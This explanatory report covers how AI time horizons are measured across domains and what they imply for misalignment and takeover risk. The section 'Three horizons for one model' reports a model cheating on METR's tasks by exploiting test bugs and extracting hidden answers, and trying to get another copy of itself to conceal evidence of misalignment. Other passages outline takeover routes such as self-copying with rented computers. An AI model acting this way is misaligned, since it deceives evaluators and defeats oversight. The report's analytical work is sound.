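# AI Time Horizons by Domain, and Which Domain Matters for Misalignment Risk

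## What a time horizon is and what it is asked to say about risk

A time horizon measures AI capability by the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. Suppose an experienced carpenter needs ten minutes to fix a wobbly chair, an hour to put up a run of shelves and two days to build a wardrobe. A trainee nearly always fixes the chair, gets the shelves right about half the time and almost never builds a usable wardrobe. The trainee's time horizon at a 50% success rate is then one hour, because the shelves take the experienced carpenter an hour, however long the trainee spends on them.

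METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave AI models 170 tasks from software and research work and compared the results with the time people needed. A person takes three seconds to pick out which of four file names is a shell script, nine minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and 56 minutes to write a script that converts data between two formats, working from examples alone. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a trade-simulation tool run thirty times faster.

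Task length is a sensible way to measure the ability of AI agents (models that act step by step through software tools) because, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), they tend to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single one.

The length of a task is based on human baselines, which are timed attempts by qualified people. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work, and used researchers' estimates instead for 21 tasks. They then fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures to find the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50% (the 50% horizon) or 80% (the 80% horizon). The 80% horizon is always shorter because the standard is higher, and in the 2025 data it was four to six times shorter.

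Readers who miss that distinction can form very different pictures of the same technology. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, stated in February 2026 that AI agents could "reliably" complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. METR's 50% estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, was 12 hours (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). Dividing by five to adjust for the higher reliability reduces this to between two and three hours. The rest of the gap is probably because the international report relied on evidence from older models.

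The doubling time is how long the best measured horizon takes to double. If the doubling time is four months, a one-hour horizon becomes an eight-hour horizon in a year. A domain is a family of tasks that call on similar skills and tools, such as contest mathematics or operating a desktop computer by mouse. A horizon describes performance only in the domain where it was measured. The horizon most often quoted is METR's 50% horizon on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, which this report calls the headline horizon.

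That number is now roughly a working week. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the suite of much longer tasks that METR moved to in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is second-hand and gives only a rough sense of scale. Estimates at the top of the range have also been imprecise before. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for the 12-hour Opus figure ran from 5 to 66 hours.

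### What a horizon does not mean

A time horizon describes how difficult a task is, measured by how long the task takes a person. It does not describe how long a model can work unattended, as METR explains in the FAQ for *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running list of measurements. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer steps and look fewer things up. A model may therefore finish a task that takes a person a week in far less time. Running unattended for a week also does not show that a model has a week-long horizon, since it may have spent the time on something easy or on nothing useful.

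A time horizon also does not apply to all work of a given length. METR expects horizons across economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, because AI ability is uneven relative to human ability. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, agrees with METR about this limit. He points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a sixteen-hour horizon on software is no evidence that a model can watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly.

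Even within the measured domain, a time horizon averages over very different tasks. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate therefore partly reflects which tasks the model can do at all, and only partly luck from one attempt to the next, which matters a lot for a system that can keep trying.

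A time horizon also depends on whose working time is measured. METR's baseliners are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they start each task without prior context. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours, and warns that someone who already knows the project would need less time. On a small set of real coding tasks from METR's own work, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and that AI agents' performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. If those ratios held generally, which is a big assumption given so few tasks, forty hours of a newcomer's work would correspond to somewhere between two and eight hours of an insider's.

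METR also uses "long task" to mean one whose parts depend on one another, such as debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one.

The last caution is that METR built the earlier suites from tidy tasks, which were self-contained, had clear instructions and could be scored by a computer. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* reviews the differences from real work that Kwa and colleagues had themselves listed. No task involved other autonomous agents, as partners or rivals, and few involved scarce resources. METR found that agents do worse as tasks get messier. Its November update includes some work that calls for judgment, on which the models did poorly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time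 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. These omissions matter for risk because anyone trying to take power would face opponents, shortages and instructions that nobody had written down.

### Misalignment, takeover and disempowerment

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers and users intended. It differs from misuse, where a person wants the harm, and from incompetence, where a system pursues the intended goal but fails. Bengio and colleagues likewise list loss of control among malfunctions, apart from malicious use. A time horizon measures only ability, so it cannot show whether a model is misaligned, but it bears on how much a misaligned model could do.

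Takeover means that AI systems gain decisive control against human wishes. Control is decisive if people can no longer reverse it by switching machines off, passing laws or sending in the police. One system or many acting together could bring this about, with or without violence.

Disempowerment, a broader term than takeover, means that humans lose effective influence over their own future. This could happen suddenly, through a takeover, or gradually, as companies and governments hand more of their decisions to AI systems until the people nominally in charge can no longer change course. The gradual route would not require any AI system to plan the outcome or defeat anyone.

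A route is a causal path by which misaligned AI could take power or leave humans without it. A capability is a prerequisite of a route if the route would fail without it. One of the dangers that motivate Kwa and colleagues' work is AI systems that copy themselves and adapt outside human control. Copies need computers to run on, so obtaining computers is a prerequisite of that route. The system doesn't need to break into other people's computers if it can rent machines with money it has earned or stolen. Many skills that look essential to a route have substitutes, and a short time horizon in a skill with a good substitute is weak reassurance.

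### From the software figure to the risk

Kwa and colleagues present METR's time horizon as a way to help judge when AI developers need stronger safeguards. They open their paper with the possibility that capable systems could develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons on their own. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (METR, 2025) describes METR's evaluation of GPT-5 before release as an assessment of the risk of "catastrophic loss of control". To supplement its capability measurements, METR had an AI system review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist of assurances.

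Others have relied more heavily on the chart. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", a claim Witkin quotes and disputes. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Investors watch it too. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* repeats the remark that the chart is holding up the world's stock markets, presenting it as only a slight exaggeration.

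A steady growth rate in time horizons can be used to forecast dates, which is true of few other measures of AI. Kwa and colleagues extended their first trend line and got a horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. But using this forecast for software tasks to predict when AI will become dangerous requires assuming that the activities that would make a misaligned system dangerous are software tasks, or at least that AI's ability in them improves at the same rate as its ability in software.

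Witkin thinks the benchmark supports almost no conclusion about existential risk because its tasks are artificial and its human baseliners are a small, unrepresentative group. Both objections concern how well METR measures software ability, and better tasks and more baselines could in principle address them. But even if METR measured software ability perfectly, the question of domain would remain, because we would still need to know what a given route to takeover or disempowerment requires and whether anyone has measured that.

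If the premise fails, the software horizon could either overstate or understate risk. It overstates risk when a route includes a necessary step at which AI lags, because strength in the other steps can't make up for it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* found that horizons for operating a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. The data go back to early 2025, so a ratio of 50 is only illustrative, but at that ratio a system with a forty-hour software horizon would have a 48-minute horizon for desktop work. A route that required long stretches of desktop work would then be closed to it.

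It might not stay closed for long. A factor of 50 is between five and six doublings, which take a little under two years at four months each, and METR judged computer use to be about two years behind. So a 50-fold lag amounts to a modest delay if both domains grow at the same speed, but the delay gets longer every year if the lagging skill grows more slowly. This is why METR wrote that when AI research or the economy is automated will probably depend on progress in the last skills to be automated.

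Such lags also appear within a single profession. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded without human help on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code for the systems that serve finished models. These are success rates, not time horizons, and the tasks may differ in length. Still, all three kinds of task are technical work at one AI company, and a forecaster who took the 79% as typical would greatly overestimate how well the agents do on the other two.

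The software time horizon understates risk when a dangerous skill has a longer horizon than software and a route to harm depends mainly on that skill. The headline horizon would then look reassuringly short even though AI could already take that route. Small differences in growth rate can cause this. METR's comparison found a doubling time of about three months for contest mathematics and about four months for its own software tasks. At those rates, a skill that started level with software would double eight times in two years while software doubled six times, leaving it with a horizon four times as long. Contest mathematics is harmless, but the method doesn't rule out equally fast growth in a more harmful skill.

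A route to harm may also require a shorter time horizon than it appears to. METR's rule about the thousand mathematics problems applies to harmful work too. A fraud that consists of ten thousand separate short conversations counts as a short task done ten thousand times, so a system with a modest time horizon could carry it out. Repetition can also make up for unreliability when failed attempts have little downside and go unnoticed. A system with a one-in-ten chance on each of twenty independent attempts has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The GPT-5 results show why the real chance may be lower, because repeated attempts don't help on a task that a model fails every time.

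## How a time horizon is estimated in a new domain

METR's software horizon rests on more than 2,500 hours of timed human work, and nobody has paid for anything comparable in driving, desktop work or contest mathematics. For its July 2025 comparison of domains, METR developed a cheaper method that reuses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks that others had already built and run models on. The method needs the models' scores and a record of how long the tasks take people. Both are often rough, which causes most of the potential errors in horizons outside software.

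### From scores to a curve

METR starts by giving every task in the benchmark a length t in human working time. It then assumes that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer:

P(success) = c + (1 − c) · σ(β · log₂(h/t))

σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. It maps zero to 50%, large positive numbers to nearly 100%, and large negative numbers to nearly 0%. The term log₂(h/t) is the number of doublings from the task's length t to h. When t equals h, this term is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. Fitting the curve means finding the h that makes it best match the model's scores.

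The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure (failures divided by successes) by e^β. At a slope of 0.6, which METR assumes when it has no better estimate, that factor is 1.8, so a model that fails half its one-hour tasks would fail about 65% of its two-hour tasks. At a slope of 0.25, it would fail only 56% of them. Slopes look larger in METR's later *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) because it writes the same curve using the natural logarithm of task length, which turns 0.6 per doubling into about 0.87.

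The curve also gives the horizon at any other success rate. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so β · log₂(h/t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39. If β is 0.6, the task must be 2.3 doublings shorter than h. Two to the power 2.3 is about five, so the 80% horizon is about one fifth of the 50% horizon. This ratio depends only on the slope, β. METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 had a shallower slope, with an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes and a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Dividing that 50% horizon by five would give 2.4 hours, about twice the fitted 80% horizon.

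The term c is the score that guessing alone would earn. It is close to zero for writing a program and 25% for a question with four options. Without this term, a model that guessed at random would seem able to answer a quarter of four-option questions of any length, and the fitted curve would be too flat. With it, a model's 50% horizon on four-option questions is the length at which it gets 62.5% of them right, which is 25 points from guessing plus half of the remaining 75.

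The average time people spend on a hard competition problem is a poor measure of its difficulty if most of them get it wrong. Where a benchmark records how often people succeeded, METR divides the average human time by that success rate. A problem on which people spend ten minutes and succeed half the time then counts as a twenty-minute problem, since a success takes two tries on average. This is a rough fix, because someone who can't solve a problem in ten minutes often can't solve it on a second try either.

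*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an online essay, proposes a bigger change, which is to measure models against people's actual reliability. People become less reliable as tasks get longer, so a fixed 50% or 80% threshold becomes harder to meet relative to human performance. The essay argues that its measure gives better evidence that time horizons are growing faster than exponentially. METR has put little weight on its data about human failures because its baseliners had weak incentives to finish long tasks. That is a fair worry, since someone who abandons an eight-hour task because it isn't worth the money hasn't shown that the task was too hard. But the essay's point about the fixed threshold still holds, and better-paid baselines would settle how much it matters.

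### Fitting with a lot of data, and with very little

METR's method for finding h and β depends on how detailed a benchmark's results are. If the results include a pass or fail for every task, METR can use maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The same procedure works if the only public scores are averages for groups of tasks, such as easy, medium and hard, provided each group has a typical human completion time.

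A horizon can be estimated from only two groups of tasks. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, on their own, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On a doubling scale, the midpoints of those ranges are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. A curve through the two scores has a slope of 0.46 and a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. OpenAI's estimates for March were 23% and 13%, which give a horizon of about 50 minutes. OpenAI doesn't publish these horizons, which are a reader's calculations from its estimates. Two scores are a weak basis for an estimate because a curve with two unknowns will pass exactly through any two scores, so the fit can't be used to check whether the curve has the right shape.

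Many benchmarks have only one total score per model, which isn't enough to determine both h and β. METR therefore fixes β near 0.6 and finds h by binary search. It picks a trial value of h, calculates the total score expected from the curve, and raises h if that score is too low or lowers it if too high, halving the search range each time.

METR's March 2026 comparison of ways to fit its own software results gives some support for using a borrowed slope. A single slope shared by all models predicted results on held-out tasks better than a separate slope for each model. But those models all attempted the same software tasks. Using a typical slope for a different domain is a much bigger assumption, and the estimated time horizon can depend heavily on it.

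### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of 2-minute, 8-minute and 32-minute tasks, guessing doesn't help, and a model scores 80% overall. With β at 0.6, a trial horizon of 32 minutes predicts a total score of 73%, which is too low. A horizon of 128 minutes predicts 89%, which is too high. The midpoint in doublings, 64 minutes, predicts 82%, and a few more steps bring the estimate to 55 minutes.

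Other slopes fit the same 80% equally well:

| Assumed slope β | Success on 2-minute tasks | Success on 8-minute tasks | Success on 32-minute tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 99% | 91% | 49% | 32 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 0.6 | 95% | 84% | 61% | 55 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 0.25 | 87% | 81% | 72% | 7.1 hours | 9 minutes |

So the same score is compatible with 50% horizons that differ by a factor of 13, while the 80% horizons hardly differ. The benchmark includes tasks on which the model succeeds 80% of the time, but for the two shallower slopes, the 50% horizon is longer than any task in the set and has to be extrapolated from the curve.

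If the model had scored 50%, its horizon would be 8 minutes at every slope, because the other two groups of tasks lie equally far on either side of 8 minutes and cancel out. A score near 50% is therefore good evidence about the 50% horizon even when the slope is a guess. At high scores, small differences in score also produce large differences in horizon. With β at 0.6, an increase in score from 50% to 60% raises the horizon from 8 minutes to 14. An increase from 80% to 90% raises it from 55 minutes to two and a half hours, and a score of 95% implies more than six hours.

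Scoring the three groups separately would help to choose between the rows of the table, but only if each group is large. With thirty 32-minute tasks, the standard error on a success rate of 60% is about nine percentage points, so a result of 61% would be hard to distinguish from the 49% that the steepest slope predicts.

This is why a good suite needs both tasks a model can solve and tasks it can't. Lee says the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little to set an upper limit on its horizon.

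Even complete task-by-task results can produce a strange estimate when few tasks are close to the horizon in length. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the pseudonymous writer shash42 points out that METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 59 minutes, although the model succeeded on nearly 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours. It had solved no tasks of two to four hours, and those failures pulled the fitted curve down at shorter lengths too. The suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours at the time, so a few tasks could shift the estimate noticeably.

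Very easy tasks can also distort the estimate. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on them, so a few careless failures make the whole fitted curve shallower. METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The fitted curve became steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed performance was strictly better. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. METR also tried reasonable alternatives to the standard curve on recent models. Some lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%, and some raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

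### When length does not predict difficulty

Estimating a horizon this way assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI. METR's comparison of domains excluded results with a slope below 0.25, where that assumption more or less fails. At a slope of 0.25, an hour-long task has only about four times the odds of failure of a one-minute task, compared with about 35 times at a slope of 0.6. One can still calculate a horizon from a nearly flat curve, but the answer depends mostly on how far one extends the curve.

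To estimate time horizons for video understanding, METR used two benchmarks of questions about videos, Video-MME and CG-Bench, and treated the length of each video as the length of the task. Models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones. One likely reason is that video length is a bad measure of how long the questions take a person. Someone with a question about a one-hour film can search the transcript or skip to the likely scene, and may find the answer in a few minutes. Answering most questions about hour-long videos therefore only shows that a model can do tasks that take people much less than an hour.

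SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, lists the price the client paid for each job. Price did not predict which jobs OpenAI's o1 could do, so although a higher price should mean more work, the benchmark has no usable measure of how long its jobs take. Clients may pay more because a job is urgent or unpleasant, or because nobody wanted it at the first price, and none of these reasons necessarily makes the job harder for a model. The benchmark may still be a good test of programming.

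By mid-2025 the best models were close to the ceiling on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions. The worked example shows that horizons become unstable near a benchmark's ceiling, and mistakes in the questions make this worse. Suppose 5% of the reference answers in the three-length benchmark above were wrong, so that a perfect model could score only 95%. With β at 0.6, the method would give that model a horizon of about six hours, even though its results show no sign of a limit.

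The problem may extend beyond these benchmarks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) cites April 2026 work by Mertens and colleagues that found only a weak link between how long tasks take people and whether AI succeeds at them, across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If that result holds up, many kinds of work may have no meaningful time horizon. AI could still be good at such work, but its success would depend on something other than task length, and forecasters would have to find out what that is.

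### The flat stretch between two and thirty minutes

On METR's software suite, task length predicts difficulty well overall. The standard curve assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, whether the task goes from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty. To test this, Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks without that assumption.

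Nguyen and Fithian used item-response theory and a spline. Item-response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. They treated the models as the students and the tasks as the questions, and estimated each task's difficulty from all the models that had attempted it. They used the spline, a flexible curve made of short pieces joined smoothly, to relate a task's difficulty to how long the task takes a human. The curve can be steep in one place and flat in another. Their fuller statistical model also allows for related tasks being hard or easy together, and for repeated attempts at one task tending to end the same way.

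The standard analysis assumes that repeated attempts at a task are independent. If they were, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Running a model eight times on one task therefore gives much less information than running it once on each of eight tasks, and counting attempts rather than tasks can make a benchmark look bigger than it is.

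Nguyen and Fithian's main finding is that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. A jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look identical on METR's chart. According to Lee, GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1 had one of 40 minutes in December 2024, so most of that tenfold rise was within the 2-to-30-minute range. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, that rise took less improvement in ability than the next tenfold rise did.

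They tested their curves by fitting them to part of the data and predicting the rest. They split the tasks by family so that near-copies of a task wouldn't appear in both parts. Both of their statistical models did better than the standard approach (with a shared slope) on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of these models' new horizons fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models, so the finding affects the chart's earlier estimates more than its recent ones.

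Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also gives each AI model an ability score that does not use minutes or hours. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability at software tasks, but one that converts ability into time a little too evenly. This is reassuring for tracking progress, but less so for predicting how a model will do on a task of a particular length, which risk assessments usually require.

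Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks could bring new flat or steep stretches, which the standard fit would not detect. This matters for the headline horizon because it is now longer than any task in the data they analysed. Other domains could have the same problem. Several of the benchmarks in METR's comparison consist mostly of tasks that take people minutes, and where only a total score is available, no analysis could show whether a benchmark has a flat stretch.

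### Whether an hour is the same everywhere

A time horizon is measured in the time humans take to complete tasks, so errors in the recorded human times carry over to the horizon. If the recorded time for every task in a benchmark is three times too long, the horizon will be three times too long. The doubling time stays the same, because the error multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor. Growth rates are therefore safer to compare between domains than horizons are, but if the recorded times are more exaggerated for long tasks than for short ones, growth will look faster than it is.

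The human times in METR's comparison come from different sources. For its software suite, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (one hour and four hours average to two). For another benchmark, the times came from one author's attempts. For a third, METR used the length of recorded demonstrations. The person in a demonstration normally knows what to do already, and so skips the reading, hesitation and wrong turns that take up much of a professional's first attempt. A task with a one-minute demonstration may well take several minutes when measured by METR's usual method.

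Estimates also differ in how they treat failure. For its software suite, METR leaves out the times of people who failed, but its correction for competition problems lengthens a task when people fail at it. If everyone spends ten minutes on a task and half succeed, it counts as a ten-minute task under the first rule and a twenty-minute task under the second.

The hour is also not perfectly uniform within the software suite. METR says that the contractors who attempted software tasks had more experience than those who attempted machine-learning or cybersecurity tasks, so an hour on a cybersecurity task is an hour of a somewhat less experienced person's time. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the lengths of 29% of the tasks are expert estimates, because timed attempts were missing or unusable. The share is much higher among the longest tasks. TH1.1, the larger suite that METR introduced in January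 2026, had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them.

METR estimates that about 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Tasks at the top of the range are more likely to have been overestimated than underestimated, because overestimating a task's length can put it there. Correcting for this might reduce the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, though METR considers that correction very uncertain and can't rule out that none is needed.

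The choice of tasks also affects the estimate, even when one organisation is trying to measure the same thing in the same domain. When METR moved to TH1.1, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the changes in horizon mainly to the new mix of tasks and random variation between runs, and to a lesser extent to new testing software.

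Some comparisons between domains hold up despite errors of this size. The gap between visual computer use and software is at least 40-fold, and only an extraordinary mistake in the human times could produce it. But a twofold difference between two domains could come entirely from who measured those times.

The choice of person could matter even more for OpenAI's research tasks. OpenAI's October figures imply a horizon of a little over two hours, which looks very short next to a headline horizon of roughly a working week. But OpenAI's estimates may refer to the time its own researchers would need, whereas METR's refer to the time newcomers would need. If so, at the ratios Kwa and colleagues found between contractors and maintainers, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher a little over two hours would take one of METR's baseliners roughly 11 to 40 hours.

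## Software, mathematics and science questions

Software has the longest record of time horizons and the best human data behind it. METR's first release, in March 2025, covered models from 2019 onward. The longest horizon doubled about every seven months over that period (196 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 162 to 223), reaching about an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lee puts GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, at about 30 seconds. An exponential curve fitted the early results much better than a straight line, and METR has seen no evidence of a slowdown since.

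By the end of 2025 the suite was short of hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a record 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper limit of over 20 hours that METR attributed to limited data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Its horizon at 80% reliability was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models.

In January 2026 METR moved to TH1.1, which more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more. The extra tasks reduced the uncertainty, lowering the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But when METR added Claude Opus 4.6 about three weeks later, on 20 February, the top of that model's interval was more than five times the estimate.

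| Model | Release or evaluation | 50% horizon on TH1.1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
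| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | too high to measure reliably |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (cheating counted as failure) | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

The first five rows are METR's figures from January 2026. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably a little high. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable.

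The estimated growth rate depends on the starting date. METR still gets a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019 when it combines the old and new results. TH1.1 alone gives 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days since 2024 in the first suite. The 89-day estimate uses the fewest models. Over a year, doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17.

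The table allows a rough check of the recent rate. Claude Opus 4.6 came out just under a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its horizon is 12 times as long, which is 3.6 doublings, or about one every three months. Both horizons are above the 2-to-30-minute range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises, so that range can't explain the speed. But the doubling time would be nearly five months if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were at the bottom of its interval, and under two months if it were at the top.

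Errors in the human times seem to affect the growth rate of time horizons less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty about each task's length included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

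ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the people who did the easy tasks would have needed longer than the recorded times to do the hard ones, and horizons would have grown faster than METR's chart implies.

### Three horizons for one model

Time horizon estimates depend on accurate scoring, and models have become good at getting credit by cheating. METR runs each task six times, uses language models and keyword searches to look for signs of cheating in the results, and has several people review the suspicious runs. In a pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on its standard agent setup.

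METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about a hidden test set. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR thinks the amount of cheating also depends on the prompts and how it words the task.

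METR normally counts these attempts as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Scoring them as successes instead of failures therefore raises the horizon by a factor of at least 24, or more than four and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, that is equivalent to a year and a half of progress.

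None of the rules for scoring cheating is quite right. Counting an attempt as a failure probably underestimates the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that METR most needed. Counting them as successes measures how long a task the model can get credit for by any means, rather than its software engineering ability. An evaluator worried about a misaligned system would still want to know that length.

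METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models on software and research tasks, but it based this on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. Because METR used the trend to interpret the measurement, GPT-5.6 Sol provides little independent evidence that the trend continued.

The cheating is also evidence about misalignment, because the model pursued a score by means its instructions ruled out. OpenAI told METR about other incidents during its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that this behaviour was overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported it, because worse tendencies would then probably be discovered too. METR said it might worry more about a later model that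 seemed to misbehave much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR's next suite, TH2, is meant to get beyond the 16-hour limit. It adds longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America. Kinniment and colleagues, who presented the results on 20 November, describe the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their post.

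The Information's figures for the new results, a horizon of about a week and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, are plausible given the older data. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between TH1.1's rates since 2023 and since 2024. At that rate, Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 would have grown to 40 hours by August. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reached a similar figure of 30 to 40 hours from Anthropic's internal index of its models' capabilities. These estimates are not fully independent, because converting the index into hours relies on the past correlation between the index and METR's horizons.

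The human times will be the weak point of any suite with tasks this long. METR usually has about four people attempt each task, so a forty-hour task requires 160 hours of paid work. Timing fifty such tasks would take 8,000 hours, about three times what Kwa and colleagues collected for the whole first suite. A horizon of a week therefore probably depends heavily on experts' guesses about how long the tasks take, as the lengths of the longest tasks in TH1.1 already did.

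### Contest mathematics, programming puzzles and science questions

METR's 2025 comparison found that software wasn't unusual among intellectual domains. It covered two sets of contest mathematics (MATH and Mock AIME), a set of competitive programming problems (LiveCodeBench) and the science questions of GPQA Diamond. As of mid-2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on these benchmarks, and the horizons were doubling every two to six months. Growth on Mock AIME was among the fastest, with a doubling time of about three months. The horizon on METR's own software tasks was about 100 minutes, in the middle of the range.

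The human times behind these figures are much less reliable than the ones METR paid for in software. For MATH, Thomas Kwa of METR built a simple app and timed himself on practice questions. For Mock AIME, which imitates a three-hour American exam of 15 questions, METR estimated how long a contestant should spend on each question, assuming the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. If the times increase by a constant ratio from one question to the next, the easiest question gets about five minutes and the hardest about 24.

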